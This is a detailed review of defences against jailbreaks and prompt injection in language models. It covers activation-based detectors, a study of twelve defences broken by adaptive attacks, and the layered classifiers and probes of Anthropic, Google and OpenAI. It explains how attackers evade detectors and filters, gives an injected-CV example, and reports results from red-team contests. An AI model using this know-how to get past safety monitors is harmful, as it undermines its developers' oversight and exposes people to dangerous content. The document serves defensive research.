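On Vicuna 7B, none of the four detectors caught any of the adapted attacks, which succeeded between 81% and 92% of the time. All these models are old and small, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. The fall in detection is more useful because it compares the same detector's results on the original and adapted attacks.

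### Why one view of the activations is not enough

An activation in Llama 3 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear detector reduces it to one score by taking its dot product with a fixed direction w. Changes at right angles to w don't affect the score, and there are 4,095 independent directions of that kind. A prompt's harmful meaning can still be represented in any of those directions, or in any layer the detector doesn't read.

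This causes no trouble while attackers are unaware of the detector. Past jailbreaks differed from harmless prompts along w because nobody had a reason to avoid that difference, and a detector trained on them learns to rely on it. Once attackers know w, they can look for a prompt that lacks the difference and still jailbreaks the model. The high detection rates in the first column of the table were accurate for the attacks tested, but those attacks weren't designed to evade the detector.

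JBShield scores a prompt in two ways and flags it as a jailbreak only if both scores are high. This reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. If each score caught 95% of jailbreaks and their errors were independent, the combined rule would catch only about 90%. An attacker also needs to lower only one score to avoid detection.

Detectors that use thousands of dimensions of the raw activations can also be evaded, as Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in work that Derya and Sunar cite. It might help to monitor a signal that the attacker cannot change without spoiling the jailbreak. Both 2026 studies tried to find such a signal by following a prompt through several layers.

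### Following a prompt through the layers

Derya and Sunar call their rebuilt defence Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens. This gives a fingerprint f of 15 numbers. RTV then calculates how unusual the fingerprint is, using the Mahalanobis distance

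d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ),

where μ is the average fingerprint of a reference group, Σ is a table of how much the 15 numbers vary and how far they vary together, Σ⁻¹ is its inverse and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. RTV calculates d once for harmless prompts and once for plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt if even the smaller distance is above a threshold. Plain harmful requests therefore pass, on the assumption that the model will refuse them itself.

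The distance accounts for readings that normally rise and fall together. Suppose the readings at two layers have a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that is 1.5 standard deviations above average at both layers has a distance of about 1.5. A prompt that is 1.5 above at one and 1.5 below at the other has a distance of about 6.7, although neither reading is unusual on its own. An attack disguised at one layer can therefore stand out because its readings at the other layers do not match.

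RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate prompts, it caught all 164 suffixes made against JBShield. With a threshold meant to flag 1%, it caught 81% of them. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

They explain this by a conflict between the attacker's two aims, since suppressing refusal moves the fingerprint away from that of a harmless prompt. That is plausible, but one piece of their evidence is weak. All 11 prompts that evaded RTV also jailbroke the model, which they take as a sign that evasion is the hard part. But about 95% of the prompts jailbroke the model anyway, so all 11 would often do so by chance.

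The 7% also applies only to suffixes. RTV detected 58% of PAIR's fluent prompts, even though they were not adapted to evade it, while JBShield detected 77%. An attacker facing RTV might do better to write ordinary English than to run the adaptive search. Derya and Sunar acknowledge this limit and suggest combining RTV with a check on the prompt's meaning. They tested only Llama 3 8B, and leave open whether an attacker who can alter embeddings would defeat RTV as Bailey and colleagues defeated earlier detectors.

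Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector proposed in the June study, uses a prompt's nearest neighbours instead of a chosen direction. Its operator collects 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten closest prompts are all harmless, and at least 25.5 if 20 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one. Harmless prompts tend to keep low averages at every layer, while jailbreaks move between harmful and harmless neighbours. An outlier detector, trained only on the averages of harmless prompts across the layers, flags prompts whose averages look unusual.

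MTK detected 95% of ordinary suffix attacks on Llama 2. It detected 76% of adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the jailbreak rate by the miss rate to estimate that 17% of adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna both escaped detection and succeeded. If the miss rate includes failed jailbreaks, this estimate relies on the assumption that an attack's success is unrelated to whether it is detected, and the true figure for Llama 2 could be as high as 24%.

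The attack was also limited because ranks change in jumps and give no usable gradient, so the researchers had to optimise against approximations of MTK. As with defensive distillation, this may make the defence look stronger than it is. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak among harmless neighbours all the way through the model.

They also measured false alarms on harmless prompts that contain sensitive words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. MTK flagged 2% of these, HiddenDetect 6%, GradSafe 9% and HSF 32%. MTK had an advantage because 200 of its harmless reference prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. Giving the other detectors similar examples usually reduced their false alarms, but they then caught fewer jailbreaks.

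Most of these figures are for a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary prompts, which is too high for a busy service. MTK detected 93% of suffix attacks at that rate, but only 74% when it could flag just 1% of harmless prompts, and 19% at 0.1%. It was still the best of the three detectors in that comparison. A detector with this trade-off could send suspicious prompts to a slower check, but it would be a poor choice for blocking them outright.

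### Who can use these defences

Circuit breakers change a model's weights, and the detectors need its activations or gradients. The developer and anyone who runs an open-weight model have access to these. A customer who uses a closed model through an API receives only text, so they have to rely on filters for the prompt and the answer or on whatever defences the developer has installed.

These defences add little computation when the model is in use. Circuit breakers add none after training, and RTV uses activations that the model calculates anyway. Some developers already use probes on activations in production, as one of several layers of defence.

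An attacker who uses the API cannot see the model's activations. The adaptive attacks on JBShield, RTV and MTK all assumed access to the weights and the detector's settings, so for a closed model their results are closer to a worst case than to what is likely. They are a better guide for open-weight models, whose users can also switch off a separate detector. Even without access to the weights, the human attackers at Scale AI broke the model with circuit breakers on about half of the requests.

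## The 2025 test of twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Several detectors that caught most ordinary suffixes failed once researchers designed attacks against them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested how widespread this problem is. The team of 14, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, adapted its attacks to each of twelve existing defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team published its results in October 2025 and presented them at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

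Only two of the twelve results are about jailbreaks. The other ten are about prompt injection, a related problem with different possible solutions.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak involves two parties, a developer who wants the model to refuse certain requests and a user who tries to get an answer anyway. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) explains that a prompt injection involves a third, an attacker who plants instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the model that screens applications to give it the top score. The user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim.

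*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hidden request to transfer fifty dollars. The same request is harmless when it comes from the account's owner, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to prevent prompt injection.

Defenders against prompt injection usually know which text to trust, so they can train a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in a web page. They can also limit the damage by restricting actions such as sending email. Neither approach helps much against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, and the harmful answer is itself the damage. The failure of a defence against prompt injection is therefore only indirect evidence about defences against jailbreaks.

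### Four groups of defences

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, marks outside content, for instance with a special character between the words, and tells the model not to obey anything marked. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. RPO, from Zhou, Li and Wang's *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024), uses an adversarial suffix defensively. It searches for a 20-token string that makes refusal more likely, and the service adds this string to the user's prompt.

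Another three defences change the model through training. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations behind harmful answers. StruQ gives the model separate channels for instructions and data, and trains it to ignore instructions in the data. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trains models to prefer answers that ignore instructions planted in the data.

Four of the twelve defences are filters that run alongside the model: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

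The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that shows the incoming data to a second model and tells it to ignore the data and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the data has probably diverted it. *MELON* (2025) describes a defence that runs an agent twice, the second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. An action that appears in both runs probably came from the outside content.

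### The attackers

Nasr and colleagues considered three levels of access: the model's weights, its output scores, and its replies alone. They used four families of attack, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human effort. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target, and was given the description of the method from the defence's paper. The automated search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

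The researchers tested the two jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They tested eight of the others on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulation in which an agent handles messages, calendars and travel plans while an attacker tries to make it take a particular action. Software can check whether the agent took that action, which is easier than judging whether an answer is harmful.

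They also held a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but did not know whether a defence was in place. At least one person succeeded at every challenge. Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the contestants together broke all of them and the search broke 69%.

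The 100% success rate is partly due to the number of participants. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Every challenge was a prompt injection, so the contest provides no direct evidence about human jailbreakers.

### Results

In the table, "original" figures come from the defence's developers, and "retest" figures were measured by Nasr and colleagues with AgentDojo's fixed attack. The retests and adaptive results on AgentDojo are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

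| Defence | Group | Attack | Success of fixed or earlier attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Access used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Prompt | Jailbreak | 6% on GPT-4, 0% on Llama 2 (original) | 99% | Output scores, and weights in a second attack |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Jailbreak | 3.8% on Llama 3, 9.8% on Mistral (original) | 100% | Output scores |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Injection | Below 2% (original), 28% (retest) | 99% | Replies |
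| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Injection | 21% (retest) | 95% | Replies |
| StruQ | Training | Injection | Below 2% for manual attacks, 58% for a gradient attack (original) | 100% | Output scores |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Injection | 2% (original), 5% (retest) | 96% | Replies |
| Protect AI | Filter | Injection | 15% (retest) | 90% | Replies and the filter's score |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Injection | 26% (retest) | 94% | Replies and the filter's score |
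| PIGuard | Filter | Injection | 0% (retest) | 71% | Replies and the filter's score |
| Model Armor | Filter | Injection | 28% (retest) | 90% | Replies and the filter's score |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Injection | Near 0% (original) | 80% | Output scores |
| MELON | Secret | Injection | 0% (retest) | 89% | Replies |

The fixed-attack rates depend heavily on the underlying model. With Meta-SecAlign as the model, only 1% of fixed attacks got past Spotlighting and 4% got past prompt sandwiching, but the adaptive search succeeded 99% of the time against both.

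Keeping MELON's design secret would have given it little protection. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy would have prevented about a fifth of the successes.

Two of the defences had already passed adaptive tests run by their own designers. Zhou and colleagues let attackers optimise against RPO's defensive string, and measured attack success rates of at most 20% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 2. Liu and colleagues trained Data Sentinel against attacks adapted to evade it, and reported that it detected them. The value of an adaptive test therefore depends on how good the attacker is, and a defence's designers may not be the people most determined to break it.

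Not every developer had overclaimed. Chen, Piet and colleagues had reported the 58% themselves and wrote that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 known jailbreak prompts and uses 800 of them to build a filter. One possible filter blocks exactly those 800 texts and nothing else. Another has learned that 95% of the prompts contain a certain phrase, and blocks any prompt with that phrase. If the model answers everything that gets through, the attack success rates are:

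| Test prompts | Filter that blocks exact copies | Filter that blocks a common phrase |
|---|---|---|
| The 800 used to build the filter | 0% | 5% |
| The other 200 from the same collection | 100% | 5% |
| New prompts from someone who knows the filter | 100% | 100% |

The first filter looks perfect if the developer tests it only on the prompts it already contains. Testing on the other 200 reveals its weakness but not the second filter's, because those prompts share the same phrase. This would be a fair test in most machine learning, where future examples tend to resemble past ones, but an attacker deliberately looks for examples that do not.

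Real defences can have the same weakness in a less obvious form. Spotlighting's attack success rate of below 2% was measured on 1,000 documents, but they all contained variations on one simple attack. RPO's developers tuned it against the same three kinds of attack that they used to measure the 6% on GPT-4. Their original paper also reports results on HarmBench, which has different requests and more kinds of attack. There, RPO only reduced the average success rate on GPT-4 from 19.2% to 15.7%. PAIR, one of the three attacks used for tuning, still succeeded on 31.2% of those requests, compared with 33.8% without RPO.

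A fixed test can also make an undefended model look safe. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, likewise criticise benchmarks that collect their attacks in advance. In their 21 scenarios, success rates were between 0% and 1% when they counted only the attacker's first turn.

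Standard automated attacks provide a reasonable baseline for testing image classifiers. No automated attack is as reliable for language models, so for now testers have to adapt the attack to each defence. Fixed sets of old attacks are still useful for identifying defences that cannot stop even those.

### Budgets, access and combined defences

Nasr and colleagues wanted a demanding test because no experiment can prove that a defence is robust. Testers can only try to break it and fail, and that failure means little unless they tried hard. There is therefore good reason to give the attacker a large budget and full details of the defence when checking a claim of robustness. The results of such a test are less useful for estimating how often ordinary attackers would succeed.

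The large budget matters less than one might expect. Across the AgentDojo tests, the median successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed hundreds of thousands. (The query counts leave out the computation of the attacking model, which was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its largest reasoning budget.)

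A better objection, especially for the two jailbreak defences, is that the attacker used the target's probabilities to measure progress, and many commercial services do not return these. Although the attacks on these two defences changed only the prompt's text, the 99% and 100% are therefore not strictly results for an attacker who sees only text. But Scale AI's red-teamers often broke circuit breakers through a chat window, and PAIR, which also needs only text, produced the 31.2% on GPT-4 with RPO.

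The prompt-injection tests also favoured the attacker by showing them what the agent did after every attempt, whereas someone who plants an instruction on a real web page may never see the victim's session. A real attacker could practise on their own account first, but the victim's task and settings might be different. A jailbreaker always sees the reply, so adaptive testing is more realistic for jailbreaks in this respect.

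The researchers also tested most of the defences one at a time, but they did combine Meta-SecAlign with each of the filters. Adding PIGuard cut the attack success rate from 96% to 64%, so most attacks still succeeded. They concluded that stacking more detectors does not fix the underlying weakness. That is plausible, but they did not test a full commercial system that also checks the model's answers and bans suspicious accounts.

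The test left out one promising group of defences, systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside content. In most of the test's scenarios, an injected instruction could not have changed the plan. These systems suit only some tasks and do not prevent jailbreaks, but because they were not tested, the twelve results do not show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

The success rates also cannot be used to rank the defences, because the models, tests and attackers differed. Data Sentinel's 80% is the accuracy with which the hijacked model performed the attacker's task, not the share of attacks that succeeded. That accuracy is about as high as for a model with no defence. Nasr and colleagues reported that they bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, so its lower figure does not mean it did better than Meta-SecAlign, whose figure was 96%.

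None of these objections justifies the original claims of near-total protection. In a September 2026 revision, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues still report a 1.9% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks on Meta-SecAlign, but accept that Meta-SecAlign remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. The software developer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection since 2022, was more pessimistic than the researchers. In a November 2025 post in his series *Prompt injection*, he doubted that anyone would develop reliable defences soon and recommended restricting what agents can do.

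### What the defences cost an attacker

A defence that eventually fails can still be worth having if it makes attacks take much more effort. The AgentDojo results give some idea of how much effort they took. The medians below include only the scenarios where the search succeeded, so they understate the effect of defences that stopped more attacks.

| Defence | Useful tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries, GPT-5 Mini |
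|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

On Gemini, changing the prompt as a defence made the attacker use about one extra query. PIGuard hindered the attacker most, more than tripling the number of queries and lowering the success rate, but it also nearly halved the number of useful tasks the agent completed. An attacker needed more queries against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence than against Gemini with any of the defences. For a company that can choose its model, that choice may matter more than adding a filter.

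Spotlighting seems to have helped more on GPT-5 Mini, where the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47%. But each search ran only once per scenario, and the researchers noted that results varied a lot between runs. They expected repeated searches to achieve a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too.

The contest produced even noisier figures. The share of successful submissions on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The contestants' skill varied widely, and some may have reused what they had learned on the undefended version, so the filter itself probably did not help the attackers.

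MELON had the clearest effect on human attackers. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, it reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. This was a single scenario, and on GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. The automated search needed a median of 20 queries to get past MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so making manual attacks harder would offer little protection against someone who had the search software.

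## Constitutional Classifiers and layered filtering

A company can layer several defences so that a jailbreak has to get past a filter on the request, the model's own tendency to refuse, and a filter on the answer. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of such a system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described a pair of safety classifiers designed to block universal jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who cannot check the answers would need reliable help with most of them.

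### From written rules to two classifiers

The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list is meant to keep the classifiers from learning to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

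A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category on both lists. Software turns these into many more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors supply ordinary harmless text. Because nobody has to collect the harmful examples by hand, the developer can change a rule, generate new data and retrain.

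The constitution describes forbidden content, so that part of the method does not depend on the type of attack. But the training data includes known types of jailbreak, and a new type might look quite different from them.

The input classifier is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned to label the whole prompt. Anthropic also trained it to block requests for encoded answers, which the output classifier might not be able to decode.

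At each token t the model writes, the output classifier gives a score sₜ between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the service stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, without waiting for a check of the finished text.

A service cannot take back a decision to stop, and the training allows for this. Suppose a harmless answer gets scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. Three of the four scores are fine, but the user still loses the rest of the answer at the third token. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replace each score with the highest so far:

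pₜ = (1 − ω) sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of the training. Once ω reaches 1, the four scores count as 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, so the penalty for a single spike grows with the length of the answer that follows it. Starting at ω = 0 keeps the early training stable, because every token then contributes to what the classifier learns.

### The first results

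Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. No single jailbreak got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

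The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so its success is weak evidence about any filter that a company could use. Anthropic traced an apparent universal jailbreak in one report to a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably did not count this against the classifiers, but a real attacker would have benefited from the fault.

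On a sample of prompts from this test, the attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for the ordinary model. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Even the 16% rate is low, probably because many participants had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful.

Sharma and colleagues then built smaller classifiers with a longer list of allowed content. They tested these on automatically generated jailbreaks for chemical-weapons questions, including some that used techniques they had left out of the training data.

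| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | With the new classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points more |
| Computing cost | – | 23.7% more |

The classifiers added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The 4.4% is a good result against attacks the classifiers had not seen, but it comes from a fixed set of attacks that nobody adapted to these classifiers.

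### The public test of February 2025

The public test did allow attackers to adapt. For a week, anyone could try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

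The total of 3,700 hours overstates how hard the system was to break, because it includes the hours of people who got stuck early, which did not help the winners. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) later estimated that each winner needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even after getting seven answers, winners needed at least three more hours for the last question, so they still had to adjust their jailbreaks from one question to the next.

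The same report argues that jailbroken answers contain less useful detail. A grader awarded points for technical details, and over the eight questions, passing answers scored about 69% as many points as answers from an unguarded model, though they scored slightly more on one question. But Anthropic acknowledges that contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the 69% partly reflects where it set the pass mark.

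A contest like this can prove that a defence is breakable and show roughly how much effort was enough, but it can't establish the least effort needed, which is what the developer most wants to know. A more skilled attacker might have needed only ten hours, and someone who intended to use or sell a jailbreak had little reason to submit it for a $20,000 prize. Since all four successes came in the last two days, a second week would probably have produced more of them.

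In other ways the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker without expert knowledge might have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who kept triggering them.

Anthropic later deployed different classifiers, which were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. It warned that they might be less robust.

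The company did not expect the classifiers to resist jailbreaks indefinitely. It predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It planned to find these jailbreaks through rewards of up to $26,000, monitoring, and paid searches of public forums and black markets. It would then repair the classifiers quickly. In one experiment, it had a language model write variations on jailbreaks from the first half of its red-teaming records and retrained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took one or two hours, although deployment could take days.

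That is impressively fast, but the later attacks came from the same red-teaming programme as the earlier ones, so many of them were probably similar. The repair also raised the false-positive rate from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions.

### Judging the question and answer together

The first system had a structural weakness because one classifier saw only the request and the other saw only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe jailbreaks in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone. For example, an answer that uses innocent names for dangerous materials may look like a harmless recipe to anyone who has not read the request.

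Disguises of this kind also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one such attack and to 32.3% with another. This offers defenders only limited reassurance, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that others might reduce capability less, and attackers would look for those.

The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which first checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request as the answer is generated. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier already worked well in this role. It used 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model now processed the answers.

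Anthropic reduced the compute needed for filtering by arranging two classifiers in a cascade. The first reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second, better classifier, which makes the decision. Suppose the first uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second uses 3, roughly the ratio in Anthropic's system. If the first passes on 10% of exchanges, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange, compared with 3 for running the second on everything. The first classifier can also be overcautious without annoying users, since its false alarms only lead to a second check.

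The final version's first stage uses a linear probe, which scores the guarded model's own activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

### How the probe learns from whole conversations

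The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that paragraph as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways.

They first averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger it. They then weighted the error at each token t by

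wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ᵤ/τ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all the tokens u that have one, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. They set τ to 1. If a harmless opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 4, each token in the later passage counts e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much. The probe is then free to give the opening a low score. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on any passage that the probe wrongly finds suspicious.

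Both changes lowered the attack success rate in tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, and using them together worked best. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Its mistakes also overlapped less with that classifier's than another separate classifier's did, so a combination of the two caught more attacks than either alone. When the probe is suspicious, the deployed system therefore calculates

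final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. That may be true for an attacker who sees only text, but attackers with access to the weights have defeated several activation detectors. The extra protection here may come mainly from using two quite different classifiers.

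### The new figures

Red-teamers again had to get answers to eight questions. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost of the safeguards | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
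| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system greatly reduces computation. Anthropic estimates that it uses about 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found so few high-risk attacks, 13 against the first system and one against the final system. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce 3.7 such attacks, and if discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the rewards and questions changed between tests. The final system may well be more robust, though, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours.

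The test's 198,000 queries are also fewer than a third of the 660,000 that Boundary Point Jailbreaking used against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, so it would probably miss an attack that needs that many. The reward programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published in 2025. But in the newer tests, the system with separate classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which the final design reduced by about a third. The final design refused slightly more than the two intermediate systems. Most of the 87% drop must therefore have come from something other than the probe and the cascade, such as better training data or different thresholds.

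### Probes for Gemini

Google also uses probes in production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from the everyday questions of programmers and security staff. The probes read only the user's input.

They found that a probe trained on short prompts could fail badly on long ones, such as a request attached to a large collection of code. Averaging scores over the whole prompt can hide a short harmful passage, much as it can hide a suffix from a perplexity filter. Using the highest score instead would catch the request but cause false alarms. If one harmless token in a million got a high score by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of causing a false alarm.

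The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token and keeps a short harmful passage from being lost among thousands of harmless tokens. The table compares this probe with two simpler ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they used to classify the same prompts.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Legitimate security questions flagged | Attacks rewritten by another model missed |
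|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Highest single token | 0% | 44.0% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 20.7% |

The new probe solves the problem of length, but it missed over two-fifths of the attacks that another model had disguised by rewriting them as natural-sounding stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A probe that flags any prompt with even one suspicious token caught nearly all the rewritten attacks, but it also flagged almost half of the long harmless prompts.

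They too combined a probe with a stronger classifier. The probe decided the cases it scored very high or very low and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so the results favour classifiers that seldom flag ordinary users. A company more worried about attacks might choose a different classifier.

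Anthropic's probe can screen the answer as well as the request, which should help when a disguised request leads to a plainly harmful answer. Kramár and colleagues list probes on outputs as future work.

### OpenAI's classifiers

OpenAI has used a cascade with a different first stage. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description, in which a fast classifier determines whether a conversation is about biology, and a second check that uses more compute runs only if it is. Recognising a topic may be easier than recognising harmful intent, and a jailbreak that makes a biology question look innocent would still reach the second check. The disadvantage is that every harmless biology question also reaches the second check.

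For the GPT-5.6 models of July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Another system scans the text of certain conversations and blocks unsafe answers in real time. OpenAI reported that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models.

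Some of the blocked activity is harmless, so blocking ten times as much does not necessarily make a defence ten times better. OpenAI acknowledged the inconvenience and let users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This is a sensible compromise if the danger comes mainly from the strongest model's abilities, and it gives harmless users something better than a refusal.

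### One million harmless requests

Anthropic's published rates allow an estimate of how many people these systems inconvenience. The table treats all refused traffic as harmless, which slightly overstates the number of mistakes. The 0.38% figure is the increase over the model's own refusals.

| Anthropic system | Refusal rate | Blocked per million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype in the invited test | About 44% | About 440,000 |
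| Updated classifiers, early 2025 | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Separate classifiers in the later comparison | 0.073% | 730 |
| Cascade with probe | 0.05% | 500 |

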